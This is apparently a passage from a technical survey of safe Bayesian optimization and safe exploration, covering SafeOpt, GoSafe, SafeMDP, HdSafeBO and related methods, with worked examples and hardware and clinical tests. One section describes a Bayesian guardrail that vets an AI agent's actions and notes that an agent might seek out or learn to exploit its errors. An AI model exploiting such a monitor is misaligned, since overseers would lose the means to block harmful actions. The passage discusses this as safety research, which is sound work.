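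GoOSE's largest measured savings in samples come from a related task, finding a safe path across a map. On 800 artificial maps, an earlier method that explored without a goal needed 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find a first path. On real terrain maps of Mars, where the constraint was the steepest slope a rover may climb, GoOSE needed 30 percent as many samples as the earlier method, and a competing method called SEO needed 38 percent. But the cost of SEO's exploration routes was 0.7 percent of the earlier method's, while GoOSE's was 12.7 percent. The rule that takes the fewest measurements may therefore not be the cheapest if moving between settings is expensive.

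The choice of rule made little difference to safety where the methods shared a safe set. In the ISE-BO tests, about 0.1 percent of trials were unsafe under both ISE-BO and SafeOpt, compared with about 38 percent for a search with no safety test. The paper reports the last figure as 0.38 percent, which is implausibly low for a search that ignores the limit, so its figures are probably fractions mislabeled as percentages. An engineer can therefore choose a rule to save trials and rely on the margin for protection. StageOpt is a natural choice when safety readings are much cheaper than performance readings, and GoOSE when an ordinary optimizer already makes sensible picks.

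### The price of caution in trials

Part of the cost of safety is unavoidable, whatever the rule. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves this for problems in which performance and the safety quantity are both linear functions of the setting. *Regret* is the total performance lost, over all trials, compared with running the best safe setting every time. On the hardest problems of this kind, apart from constant factors, every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

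max( d√T, (1 − r₀)/Δ² )

Here d is the number of variables, T is the number of trials, r₀ is the performance of the known safe setting on a scale where the best is 1, and Δ is that setting's distance from the safety limit. Without a safety limit, an algorithm can achieve regret of about d√T, so the other term is the extra regret caused by the limit. Halving Δ quadruples that term.

A seed with a performance of 0.8 and a headroom of 0.05 gives a second term of 80, while one with a performance of 0.5 and a headroom of 0.1 gives 50. The seed that performs worse can therefore be the better starting point, because the search can move away from it in larger steps.

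The algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) begins with a phase that only explores. This phase must last longer when the best setting is closer to the safety limit. After that, the algorithm performs as well as one without a safety limit.

Losalka (2024) notes in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* that, in the more general GP setting, expanding the safe set can cause high regret, because the runs that reveal most about safety may perform badly. The paper shows that the average loss per trial can fall to zero if safety changes in only one direction with one of the variables, for example, if headroom always falls as temperature rises. Engineers often know from physics which direction that is.

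### Bounding harm by the worst theory still plausible

The methods so far use one statistical model to assess whether a setting is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the most pessimistic of many models. They apply this to a guardrail that would check each action an AI agent proposes and reject it if the chance of harm might be too high.

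A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise and when harm follows. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers the weight as data come in. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier theories. Its estimate of the risk is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives. In an invented example, four theories disagree about one action:

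| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.080 | 5% |
| C | 0.015 | 60% |
| D | 0.005 | 99% |

The weighted average risk is 1.9 percent. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and reports 5 percent. With α = 0.01, it also keeps C and reports 60 percent.

If the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, however long the process runs and however the agent chooses its actions. When this bound holds and α is smaller than that product, the true theory always stays in the group, so the reported risk is never below the true risk. Like a uniform band, the guarantee covers all times and actions at once, so it holds even for an agent that seeks out the guardrail's mistakes.

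The main assumption is that the true theory has a positive prior weight. It plays the same role as the norm bound in SafeOpt, and users can't verify either from data. The proofs also require theories that can be numbered one by one, so they do not apply directly to a GP, which spreads its probability over a continuum of curves and gives each curve zero weight. The guarantee further assumes exact weights, which are impractical to compute for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to correct for approximation errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

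One test of the guardrail used a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal weights on 1,024 possible reward patterns. For a 5 percent failure risk, α would have to be below about 0.00005.

Over 10,000 games per configuration, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were common. Intermediate values did about as well as using the weighted average risk. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50 percent chance of harm, even though its estimates were often high enough across all actions.

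Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 percent risk per action, because small risks added up here too.

Exploration slows because pessimistic theories take time to discard. Suppose an action truly has a 0.1 percent chance of harm, and another theory with the same prior weight as the true one puts the chance at 5 percent. Each harmless run lowers the pessimistic theory's relative weight by about 5 percent, so it takes about 200 harmless runs to push it below α = 0.00005. A theory that puts the chance at 1 percent takes about 1,100. If the accepted risk is 2 percent, the action can't be run until the 5 percent theory is discarded, so the evidence against that theory has to come from other actions. Their results help only if the theories link the actions' outcomes, as a kernel links the headroom at 94 and 96 °C.

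A theory that predicts harm only from actions nobody has tried may never lose weight, no matter how much data the permitted actions supply. The guardrail has no equivalent of an expander, a permitted action chosen because it could rule out such a theory. In the game, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent, which would supply the missing evidence without the agent taking the risk.

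## Using fallbacks to reach safe settings cut off from the start

In the example with settings 0 to 10, SafeOpt returned setting 2, whose value is 2.7. Setting 10 is also safe and has a value of 3.2, but SafeOpt could not reach it because setting 6, which lies between them, is unsafe.

The safety test cannot certify settings across such a gap. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the search could certify 7 from 5 only if the value at 5 were at least 2, but then the value at 6 would be at least 1, so 6 would be safe too. Any guarantee that extends across a gap would also cover the settings inside it. With several variables, a search can sometimes go around an unsafe region, but it can't leave a safe region that unsafe settings surround completely. A GP's own confidence band has a similar limit, which *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* traces to the model's uncertainty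 growing beyond the edge of the region the search can reach. The newest proofs have the same limitation, and Tokmak and colleagues guarantee only the best setting in the reachable set.

### Switching to a backup controller in time

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event with a safe or unsafe outcome, but a trial on a real machine takes time, and the machine's state changes along the way. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that time to intervene. The algorithm tries a setting it can't certify as safe and monitors the system's state, such as a pendulum's angles and speeds. If the state nears the edge of the region that proven controllers can handle, the algorithm switches to one of them.

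The safe set therefore contains pairs of a setting and a state. A pair belongs to it if a controller with that setting, taking over in that state, keeps the system within its limits from then on. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can neither expand the safe set nor improve the result.
2. Start the system in other states, still with certified pairs only, to learn which states each setting can handle.
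3. Try the most uncertain setting outside the safe set. If the state reaches the edge of the region with known backups, switch to a backup. If it never does, add the setting to the safe set and return to stage 1 around it.

Suppose the eleven settings are gains for a balancing robot that must not tilt beyond 30 degrees, and the controller at setting 2 can recover from any tilt up to 20 degrees. Setting 10 is farthest from the data, so GoSafe tries it first. The robot sways to 12 degrees and settles. Setting 10 joins the safe set, and its reading of 3.2 is high enough to certify settings 8 and 9 immediately. At setting 6 the robot would keep tilting, and the controller at setting 2 would take over at 20 degrees. An interrupted run might have turned out safe, so GoSafe allows a retry if it later learns backups for more states.

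The safety proof needs SafeOpt's assumptions about the kernel, the norm bound and the seeds, along with several about the machine. The machine's future states must depend only on its present state and the controller. Sensors must measure the state continuously, and the safety limit must apply to the state at each moment, as a minimum distance to an obstacle does. The machine must also approach danger slowly enough for the backup to take effect.

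Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every moment of every trial, including the interrupted ones. GoSafe also comes within ε of the best setting in an enlarged reachable set. That set contains the overall optimum if a run with the optimal setting never touches the edge of the region where backups exist. If the best setting is safe but takes the system through states that no backup covers, GoSafe may interrupt it every time and never identify it as the best.

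Baumann and colleagues tuned two gains on a Furuta pendulum, with a constant β of 3 and limits of 90 degrees on the angles of the pole and the arm. After 20 SafeOpt trials and 100 trials from other starting states, the search began trying uncertified gains. The backup cut most of these trials short, but the search eventually found a second safe region, where the best controller was slightly better than the best in the original region. The pole never dropped in any of several runs of the whole procedure. Constrained optimization found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. It is arguably the better choice for a sturdy pendulum, but the extra hundred or more trials are worthwhile on a machine that a single fall would damage.

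### Collecting backups from ordinary runs

Stage 2 becomes impractical as machines get more complicated, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the combined number of settings and state variables. It also requires operators to start the machine in any state the algorithm selects. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this stage by finding backups in the data from each safe run. If a run with setting *a* stays safe throughout, *a* can serve as a backup in every state the run passed through, because the rest of the run would unfold the same way however the system had reached that state. A four-second run with 250 readings per second therefore provides a backup for 1,000 recorded states.

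During an uncertified trial, the algorithm compares the current state x with the stored ones. It lets the trial continue only while some backup setting a′, recorded in state x′, satisfies

l(a′) ≥ Lₓ (‖x − x′‖ + Ξ)

for every limit. Here l(a′) is the lowest plausible headroom of the run with a′, Lₓ is the fastest rate at which headroom can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two readings. Suppose a backup guarantees 5 cm of clearance from a wall, Lₓ is 1, and the arm moves at most 1 cm between readings. The trial may then continue while the arm is within 4 cm of the recorded state. When a reading first shows a greater distance, the arm is at most 5 cm away, so the backup can still keep it from hitting the wall. Since GoSafeOpt never explores other starting states, it may know fewer backups than GoSafe and interrupt more trials.

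Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm. In 20 simulated runs of 200 trials each, with six state variables and two settings to tune, SafeOpt never improved on its starting controller. GoSafeOpt found separate safe regions and a considerably better controller. On average, 99.9 percent of its trials were safe, which suggests about four violations in 4,000 trials. The violations occurred during ordinary SafeOpt steps in a newly found region, where Sukhija and colleagues suspect the constraint changes abruptly. The jump to that region had succeeded, but the model fitted less well there.

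On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three gains for following a path around a wall. It had no safety violations in three runs of 50 trials each, and it ended with a considerably better controller than a version of SafeOpt built for searches over more variables. A true violation rate of up to 2 percent would still be consistent with 150 trials without a violation. Nobody could show that this task had separate safe regions, so the improvement may have come from jumping ahead within a single region.

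### When each trial moves the system

So far, the operators could return the machine to its starting state after every trial. A rover exploring a planet can't be reset this way. Each move changes its position, and it can end up on a flat crater floor that is safe to stand on but impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defined safety as keeping the ability to return. It pointed out that algorithms which assume a way back always exists would break most physical systems before learning much.

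Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this idea with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if it meets three conditions:

1. The confidence interval shows that the state is safe.
2. The system can get there through safe states.
3. From there, it can get back to the earlier safe set through safe states.

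SafeMDP picks the most uncertain expander among these states, travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading. If the result of every move is known in advance and SafeOpt's other assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ it never enters an unsafe state. It also finds everything safely reachable, up to an accuracy ε, after finitely many readings.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on real elevation data from a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees for caution. Whether a move is safe depends on the height difference, so the rover may drive down into a crater but not back out. In 525 steps, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the slope condition,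 it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. These runs used a constant β of 2 instead of the schedule in the proof.

A rover whose wheels slip may not end up where it steered. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to moves with random outcomes whose probabilities are known. A move counts as safe only if every place the rover might land is safe and allows a return. To find such places on a grid, the algorithm starts with all squares that pass the safety test, then deletes any square that lacks a move with some chance of progress toward home and no chance of leaving the remaining squares. Each deletion can disqualify neighboring squares, so the algorithm repeats the check until it deletes no more.

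The rover will eventually get home from any remaining square, but it may take a long time. If the way back requires three moves in a row to go as intended, each with a 35 percent chance, an attempt succeeds about 4 percent of the time. After 100 attempts, the chance that the rover is still out is about 1 percent.

Shinde and colleagues used that same 35 percent in a simulated test, with the rover sliding diagonally the rest of the time. In 80 trials on eight maps, their method always reached its goal and never broke the safety limit. A version of GoOSE that didn't account for the randomness broke the limit in 65 percent of trials.

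Continuous maps were harder. On these maps, the method drops the return condition and checks only that the likely landing area is safe. It broke the limit in 6.8 percent of 425 trials, compared with 49.8 percent for the version that ignored randomness, and reached the goal in 70 percent. Lowering β whenever the search got stuck raised the success rate to 88 percent and the violation rate to 9.9 percent. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations and failed attempts to poorly chosen GP parameters, which a return condition would not fix.

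The same approach can treat an unfamiliar object's response to a push as a random move. In 55 simulated trials, a robot arm had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any too far. When the method ignored randomness, the arm broke this limit in 51 percent of trials. Assuming a little randomness reduced that to 3.6 percent. Assuming slightly more eliminated violations but lowered the rate of reaching the goal from 82 to 76 percent.

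### Borrowing data from simulators and other machines

Data from a related task can show that a region beyond the gap is safe before anyone runs the machine there. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* fits one GP to the safety quantity of two tasks, such as a simulator and the real plant, and estimates how strongly the tasks are related. The simulator can supply readings from both sides of the gap because running it can't damage the plant. The method computes the simulator data's part of the model once and reuses it, so each update stays fast even when there is a lot of that data.

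A simplified model shows how much the plant's predictions depend on the correlation between the tasks. If the simulator and plant values both have a prior standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, then after an exact simulator reading s, the plant's predicted value is ρs, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²). In the eleven-setting example, σ is 2. Suppose the simulator correctly gives 3.2 at setting 10 but wrongly gives 2.0 at setting 6, where the true value is −0.2. With β = 2 and without the plant's own readings, the lower edges of the bands are as follows.

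| Assumed correlation | Lower edge at 10 | Lower edge at 6 | Settings permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.79 | 0.65 | 10, and the unsafe 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.80 | 10 |
| 0.6 | −1.28 | −2.00 | neither |

An overestimated correlation leads directly to an unsafe trial, and the error is hard to detect because the search can compare the simulator with the plant only at settings it has already run. It must therefore use their agreement at settings 0 to 5 to judge whether the simulator is accurate at 6 and 10.

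*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from Ericsson, tunes the tilt of a mobile-network antenna using readings from the most similar other antenna. A new antenna has no tilt data, so the method judges similarity by a different setting, beamwidth, and then copies ten tilt readings. It attaches the correlation between the two antennas to these readings as a context, so that they count for less than the new antenna's own. In one beamwidth example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions.

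In simulations of 15 network scenarios, the method found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt. That could save a week on a live network, where one measurement often takes a day. When the researchers deliberately borrowed data from the least similar antennas, with average correlations of 0.39 for beamwidth and 0.15 for tilt, the search was about as fast as without borrowed data. But the comparison does not count violations, which are the main danger of misleading data. The kernel may also discount data from dissimilar antennas too little. If the context has the same length scale of 1 as the antenna settings, the kernel treats readings from an antenna with a correlation of 0.15 as about 0.70 correlated with the target antenna's own readings. The researchers leave setting a minimum correlation for donor antennas to future work.

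Operators who have a backup controller can also use a simulator to choose where to look beyond the gap. They treat the first run there as uncertified and keep the backup ready.

### Where no fallback exists

A backup works only while the system can still recover. Suppose a reaction produces 100 kW of heat at 80 °C, and this doubles with every further 10 °C, while full cooling removes 5 kW for each degree above the cooling water's 20 °C. At 100 °C both figures are 400 kW. Above that, the reactor heats up even at full cooling, so no temperature controller can serve as a backup. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C per second and the cooling valve takes three seconds to open, the system has to switch to full cooling by 94 °C. An operator might still stop the reaction by injecting an inhibitor, but the batch would be lost.

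Some experiments can't be interrupted in time to prevent harm. A swallowed dose keeps entering the blood after the first symptom appears, and a better dose tomorrow does not remove it. Stopping an infusion helps if the body clears the drug in minutes, but does little if clearance takes days. If two reagents react as soon as they are mixed, the operators have no time to intervene.

Switching to a backup can also fail when the safety limit applies to a running total. If a trial uses 60 percent of a permitted radiation dose before the backup takes over, and the backup uses another 50 percent, the total exceeds the limit even though each part alone would be safe. Sukhija and colleagues exclude such limits from their proof for this reason.

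In these cases, the operators can accept the best setting in the reachable set or look for a second seed beyond the gap, for example in the records of a plant that already runs there. The evidence that the second seed is safe must be as strong as it was for the first, since SafeOpt will expand from it with the same confidence. If a few violations are acceptable, a search with a failure budget can also cross the gap.

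## Searching many variables at once

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings, and in every round it must check whether each one is safe. With 20 values for each variable, two variables give 400 settings and six give 64 million. Tuning two ordinary industrial controllers together, each with three gains, already takes six variables.

A modern computer can predict the headroom at 64 million settings fairly quickly, but finding all the expanders takes far longer because it requires checking every safe setting against every uncertified one. If one setting in a thousand is safe, that is about 4 trillion pairs. With ten variables, the grid has 10 trillion settings, and storing one number for each would take about 80 terabytes. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical beyond about three variables, and most hardware studies tune only a few.

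A coarser grid can stop the search entirely. Suppose a reading certifies as safe every setting within one fifth of a variable's range. With five values per variable, six variables give only 15,625 settings, but neighboring settings are a quarter of the range apart. No neighbor can be certified, so the search never leaves its seed.

Each test also provides evidence about a smaller share of the space as variables are added, however fast the computer is. This is because a certificate based on distance covers a ball of fixed radius around the tested setting, and that ball fills less of the space in higher dimensions. The table uses a radius of one fifth of the range throughout.

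| Variables | Settings on the grid | Share of the space one run certifies, at most | Runs needed to cover the space, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 12.6% | 8 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 3.4% | 30 |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.033% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 0.000026% | 3.8 million |

A safe search cannot cover a ten-variable space this way, but it may not need to. Opposite corners of the space are only about 3.2 times the range of one variable apart, so 16 steps of one fifth of that range would connect them if every setting along the way were far enough inside the safety limit. Methods for many variables therefore look for a good path from the seed instead of mapping the whole safe set.

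### Replacing the grid with a solver

The simplest change keeps SafeOpt's safety test but finds the next setting without checking a fixed list. Particle swarm optimization moves a small group of candidate settings, called particles, through a computer model of the space. At each step, a particle heads partly toward the best setting it has found and partly toward the best the whole swarm has found. Rikky Duivenvoorden and colleagues adapted SafeOpt to this technique in 2017. The version in the SafeOpt package uses separate swarms of 20 particles to look for maximizers and expanders.

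A particle can enter an unsafe region without causing harm, because the machine is run only at the setting the software finally proposes. If that setting passes the usual test, it is as safe as it would be under SafeOpt with the same margin. But a swarm can miss an expander, so the proof that SafeOpt finds the best reachable setting does not apply to the swarm version. The package also sets β to 2 by default, and Fiedler and colleagues describe the swarm version's safety guarantees as heuristic.

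Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, keep SafeOpt's rule for choosing a run. They write the search for the most uncertain maximizer and the most uncertain expander as two optimization problems, which they solve numerically from starting points that already satisfy the constraints. On an industrial precision positioning system, this took a seventh of the computation of a grid search, and tracking was 30 percent better than with an existing safe learning algorithm. Such a solver can still settle on a poor candidate, so it may also miss expanders.

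LoS-GP-UCB, the variant of LoSBO for more variables, has the strongest guarantee of the grid-free methods. Each reading y shows that a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around the tested point is safe, where E is the noise limit, h the safety threshold and L the Lipschitz constant. With a reading of 1.0, a noise limit of 0.2, a threshold of 0 and a slope of at most 4 per full range, the radius is one fifth of the range. The safe set is the union of these balls. An ordinary local optimizer maximizes μ + βσ within each ball from several starting points, and the best point across all the balls is tested next. LoSBO's safety guarantee applies unchanged.

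On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the computed β. Fiedler and colleagues then tried it on standard test functions with two, six and ten variables, comparing it only with random search. They obtained the Lipschitz constant by evaluating each function on a fine grid, which no operator could do on a plant. The single constant must also be large enough for the most sensitive variable, which shrinks the ball in all the others unless the operators rescale the variables first.

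### One line at a time

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, turn the large problem into a series of small ones. Their algorithm, LineBO, repeats four steps:

1. Start from the best setting found so far.
2. Choose a direction, which can be random, along a single variable, or an estimate of the steepest improvement.
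3. Run an optimizer on the line through the current setting in that direction. The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt.
4. Move to the best setting on the line and choose a new direction.

Searching along a line takes only a few hundred grid values, whether the problem has two variables or 40. One GP can model the readings from all the lines, so earlier runs help certify settings as safe on later lines.

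SafeLineBO inherits SafeOpt's safety guarantee on each line, under the same assumptions, but it is less able to find the best setting. For example, a safe region might be U-shaped, with the seed at the top of the left arm, the best setting at the top of the right arm, and poor performance at the bottom. SafeOpt can explore down the left arm and up the right. SafeLineBO always returns to the best setting it has found so far, which stays in the left arm, and every straight line from there to the overall best crosses the unsafe gap. This problem can't arise if the safe region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

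Even without safety limits, searching along random lines is a slow way to find a distant optimum. In the worst case under the convergence proof, halving the error takes four times as many lines if five variables affect the result, and about 1,000 times as many if 21 do. Progress is much faster close to an optimum, where the number of runs needed grows only as a power of the number of variables. SafeLineBO is therefore best suited to improving a setting that is already fairly good.

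In tests on standard functions with a safety limit, the method clearly beat SafeOpt in two variables and the swarm version in more. Kirschner and colleagues also tuned up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an X-ray source. They enforced a minimum pulse energy as the limit because the monitors for lost electrons were out of use. In the later paper *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues limited how far each run may move the settings.

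*BOIDS* (2024) reports that LineBO performs worse than newer methods when there are many variables, and suggests that searching along single lines in random directions may exclude too many promising settings. Most of those newer methods have no safety test, however.

### Searching a compressed space

Another approach is to search fewer variables. *Opening the Black Box* uses a fast simulator and a genetic search to find the parts of the space likely to contain good settings, then runs a method such as SafeOpt only there. The paper reports tuning a quadrotor controller with 48 parameters this way. An inaccurate simulator may send the search to the wrong region, but the method still uses real readings to judge which settings are safe.

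Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, go further with HdSafeBO, an algorithm for problems with hundreds or thousands of variables. Each round works as follows:

1. An encoder turns every past setting into a short list of numbers, and the GPs for performance and safety are fitted to these compressed settings.
2. The algorithm draws a box around the best safe setting so far.
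3. Within the box, it keeps the compressed settings that pass an optimistic safety test.
4. It draws a random function from the performance GP and picks the setting where that function is highest.
5. A decoder turns the choice back into a full setting for the machine.
6. After several successes in a row the box doubles in width, and after several failures it halves. An unsafe result counts as a failure even if performance improved.

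The compression has to preserve distances because kernels like the reactor's depend only on how far apart two settings are. If decoding exactly preserves the distance between any two compressed settings, the GP makes the same predictions in both spaces, and any guarantee for the compressed search also holds for the machine.

No encoder can preserve every distance when it reduces 1,000 variables to 50. The proof requires distances to be preserved only among the settings the decoder can produce. Those settings then form something like a flat sheet inside the full space. The search stays on this sheet, so it misses the best setting if that lies elsewhere. Wei and colleagues build the sheet with either principal component analysis or a neural network. Principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which example data vary most. The neural network, trained with a penalty for distorting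 distances, can also learn curved sheets.

### What the optimistic test guarantees

HdSafeBO adds a margin to the predicted headroom, whereas SafeOpt subtracts one. A setting passes if μ + βσ ≥ 0, so HdSafeBO excludes only settings that look unsafe even under an optimistic estimate. In the reactor example, with β = 2, this test would accept 110 °C, where the predicted chance of harm is 48 percent. A narrow box might still keep the search from jumping that far.

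Wei and colleagues prove that each trial is safe with probability at least α if

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α

where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. The proof assumes that the safety function is a draw from the GP. They used β = 2 in their main experiments, and Φ(2) = 0.977, so the guaranteed probability of safety is only 2.3 percent. A guarantee of 50 percent needs β = 0. For 90 percent, β must be −1.28, which turns the rule back into a cautious one that subtracts a margin.

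A second theorem limits the expected total size of the violations, but the limit depends on γ, the most information the readings could provide. For the reactor's kernel, the known bound on γ grows like (ln T)^(d+1) for T trials and d variables. With 50 variables and 500 trials, that is about 10⁴⁰, far too large for the theorem to give a useful limit. The box reduces γ by an unknown amount.

HdSafeBO's evidence of safety therefore has to come from its experiments.

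### From random functions to a simulated hand

The first test used random functions of 1,000 variables, only 40 of which mattered, and compressed the variables to 50. SafeOpt could not expand from its starting points. Over 100 runs, 81 percent of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77 to 78 percent for five competitors, and it found better settings. But the safety threshold was 0.75 below the functions' average. If their standard deviation was 1, as is usual in such tests, about 77 percent of randomly chosen settings would be safe. In that case, the competitors were about as safe as random choice, and HdSafeBO was only slightly safer.

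The second test simulated a hand that had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller set the activity of 55 muscles from 65 measurements, so it had 55 × 65 = 3,575 parameters. Principal component analysis replaced the 55 muscles with five patterns of combined muscle activity, which left 5 × 65 = 325 parameters. To find the patterns, Wei and colleagues first trained a reinforcement-learning agent in the simulator and recorded about 107,000 examples of muscle activity. A team without a good simulator would need another source for this data.

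The safety quantity was the speed at which a dropped bottle landed, and the threshold was the average speed under random control. With all 3,575 parameters, no competitor improved on its starting point. With 325, the competitors that made progress were slower than HdSafeBO and tried more unsafe settings.

When Wei and colleagues varied β from 0 to 16, safety worsened slightly at most. The test rejects almost nothing at β = 16, so it can't explain much of the safety in this task. Removing the box made both performance and safety worse. They also report that the search made more unsafe choices early on without the optimistic rule, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of β.

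In a smaller test with six compressed variables, HdSafeBO had to generate images of handwritten digits with strokes as thick as possible while keeping the digits recognizable to a classifier. Its total violation was 63 percent lower than that of the next-best optimizer.

### Stimulating a patient's spinal cord

Wei and colleagues also tuned an electrode array implanted in the spinal cord of a paraplegic patient. Each setting specifies the roles of 16 contacts and the strength of the current, 17 variables in all. They aimed to activate one muscle group at a time with little effect on the others.

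The software converted each setting into a map of the electric field with 52 × 14 = 728 pixels, and a neural network compressed the map to 16 numbers, barely fewer than the number of variables in the original setting. This turned on/off choices for the contacts into a continuous space where nearby points produce similar fields. In a simulation where nearly half of the settings were safe, HdSafeBO achieved the best muscle control and the highest share of safe trials.

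For the patient, the team began with 132 trials of settings commonly used in therapy. Over the following month, the algorithm chose the settings for 441 trials and the therapists chose them for another 63. After each trial, the patient and the therapists rated its safety. They rated three of the algorithm's settings unsafe because the legs moved strongly, but there was no pain or injury. Those three are 0.7 percent of the algorithm's trials, and if the trials were independent, the data are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 percent. Control improved for seven of the eight muscle groups.

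This is far better than the guaranteed 2.3 percent chance of safety, probably largely because of the restrictions around the algorithm. Clinical knowledge limited which contact combinations it could try, and therapists supervised every trial. No comparison group received random settings from the same restricted range, so it is unclear from this trial how much the algorithm added to safety. Wei and colleagues warn that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem.

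Computing took about 12 seconds per round in the stimulation problem, while a trial with the patient took one to two minutes. However, the time needed to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of trials, which rules out very long searches and is one reason to estimate safety with neural networks instead.

### If the compression distorts distances

A distorted map can make an untested setting look closer to a safe one than it is. Suppose a single run in the reactor gave 1.0 bar of headroom, and a candidate lies four units away on the compressed map. With the same kernel, a length scale of 10 and β = 2, the candidate passes even SafeOpt's cautious test, and the model gives it a 1 percent chance of harm. The table shows the chance of harm the same model would give using the true distance.

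| True distance | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 10 | 23% |

A map that shortens a distance from 6 to 4 multiplies the risk by about seven, and nothing in the model's output reveals it.

Wei and colleagues tested their stimulation network on 10,000 settings and found a correlation of 0.97 between distances before and after compression, compared with 0.89 for a network trained without the penalty. A correlation of 0.97 still leaves scatter of about 23 percent of the spread in the distances. It is also an average over all pairs, and a single badly shortened distance near the safety limit can cause an unsafe run. For HdSafeBO with β = 2, distortion hardly weakens the guarantee, which ensures almost nothing even with a perfect map.

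A cautious search needs a worst-case bound on how much decoding stretches distances. If two decoded settings are never more than c times as far apart as their compressed versions, a quantity with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most c × L per unit of compressed distance. LoS-GP-UCB could search the compressed space with c × L as the Lipschitz constant and keep its guarantee. With c = 1.5, the radius of every certified ball would shrink by a third.

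The readings must also come from settings on the sheet. If the encoder moves a past setting onto the sheet, its reading is assigned to a slightly different setting, and the search may certify neighbors of a setting nobody has run. Starting from seeds that the decoder produced and operators tested without changes avoids this error.

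## Using neural-network uncertainty as the safety check

HdSafeBO compresses the settings with a neural network but still estimates safety with a GP. A network can also estimate safety by predicting the headroom at each setting and supplying the standard deviation that the safety test subtracts. Networks can model relationships that a GP can't, but SafeOpt's proof does not cover their standard deviations.

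One reason to switch from GPs to neural networks is that fitting a GP to many results takes a lot of computing. *Deep Learning for Bayesian Optimization of Scientific Problems with High-Dimensional Structure* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds that GPs suit problems with a few continuous variables, and that someone has to design a kernel by hand for each new kind of image or molecule. A network can learn from data which molecules behave alike. On three problems (a layered nanoparticle, a photonic crystal and a set of small molecules), networks often found good designs with fewer trials and less computing than GPs.

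A network can also predict many quantities at once. For the nanoparticle, Kim and colleagues trained networks to predict the whole spectrum of scattered light and then calculated the score from it, which improved the search considerably. In the reactor, a network could predict the pressure throughout a run, and the software would take the peak from that curve.

Abrupt safety limits are another reason to use neural networks. A GP's kernel assumes gradual change, so the model blurs a sudden step, and the norm-based guarantees do not cover it.

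### Where the standard deviation comes from

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point and sometimes on a different part of the data. Its prediction is the average of the networks' outputs, and its uncertainty is the spread of those outputs. Ensembles of five or ten networks are common.

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and Bayes' rule updates this distribution as results come in. To estimate uncertainty, the software draws many sets of weights from the distribution and measures how much their predictions differ. The updated distribution has no exact formula, so it has to be approximated. The most accurate method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is slow and practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

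*Last-layer methods* use a trained network to turn each setting x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, and then fit a GP or a Bayesian linear regression to those features. The simplest version uses the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) in the same formula for σ² as before. It treats the features as certain. If the network gives a safe and an unsafe setting nearly the same features, a good reading at the safe one makes the model predict, with low uncertainty, that the unsafe one is safe too.

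### Why SafeOpt's guarantee does not carry over

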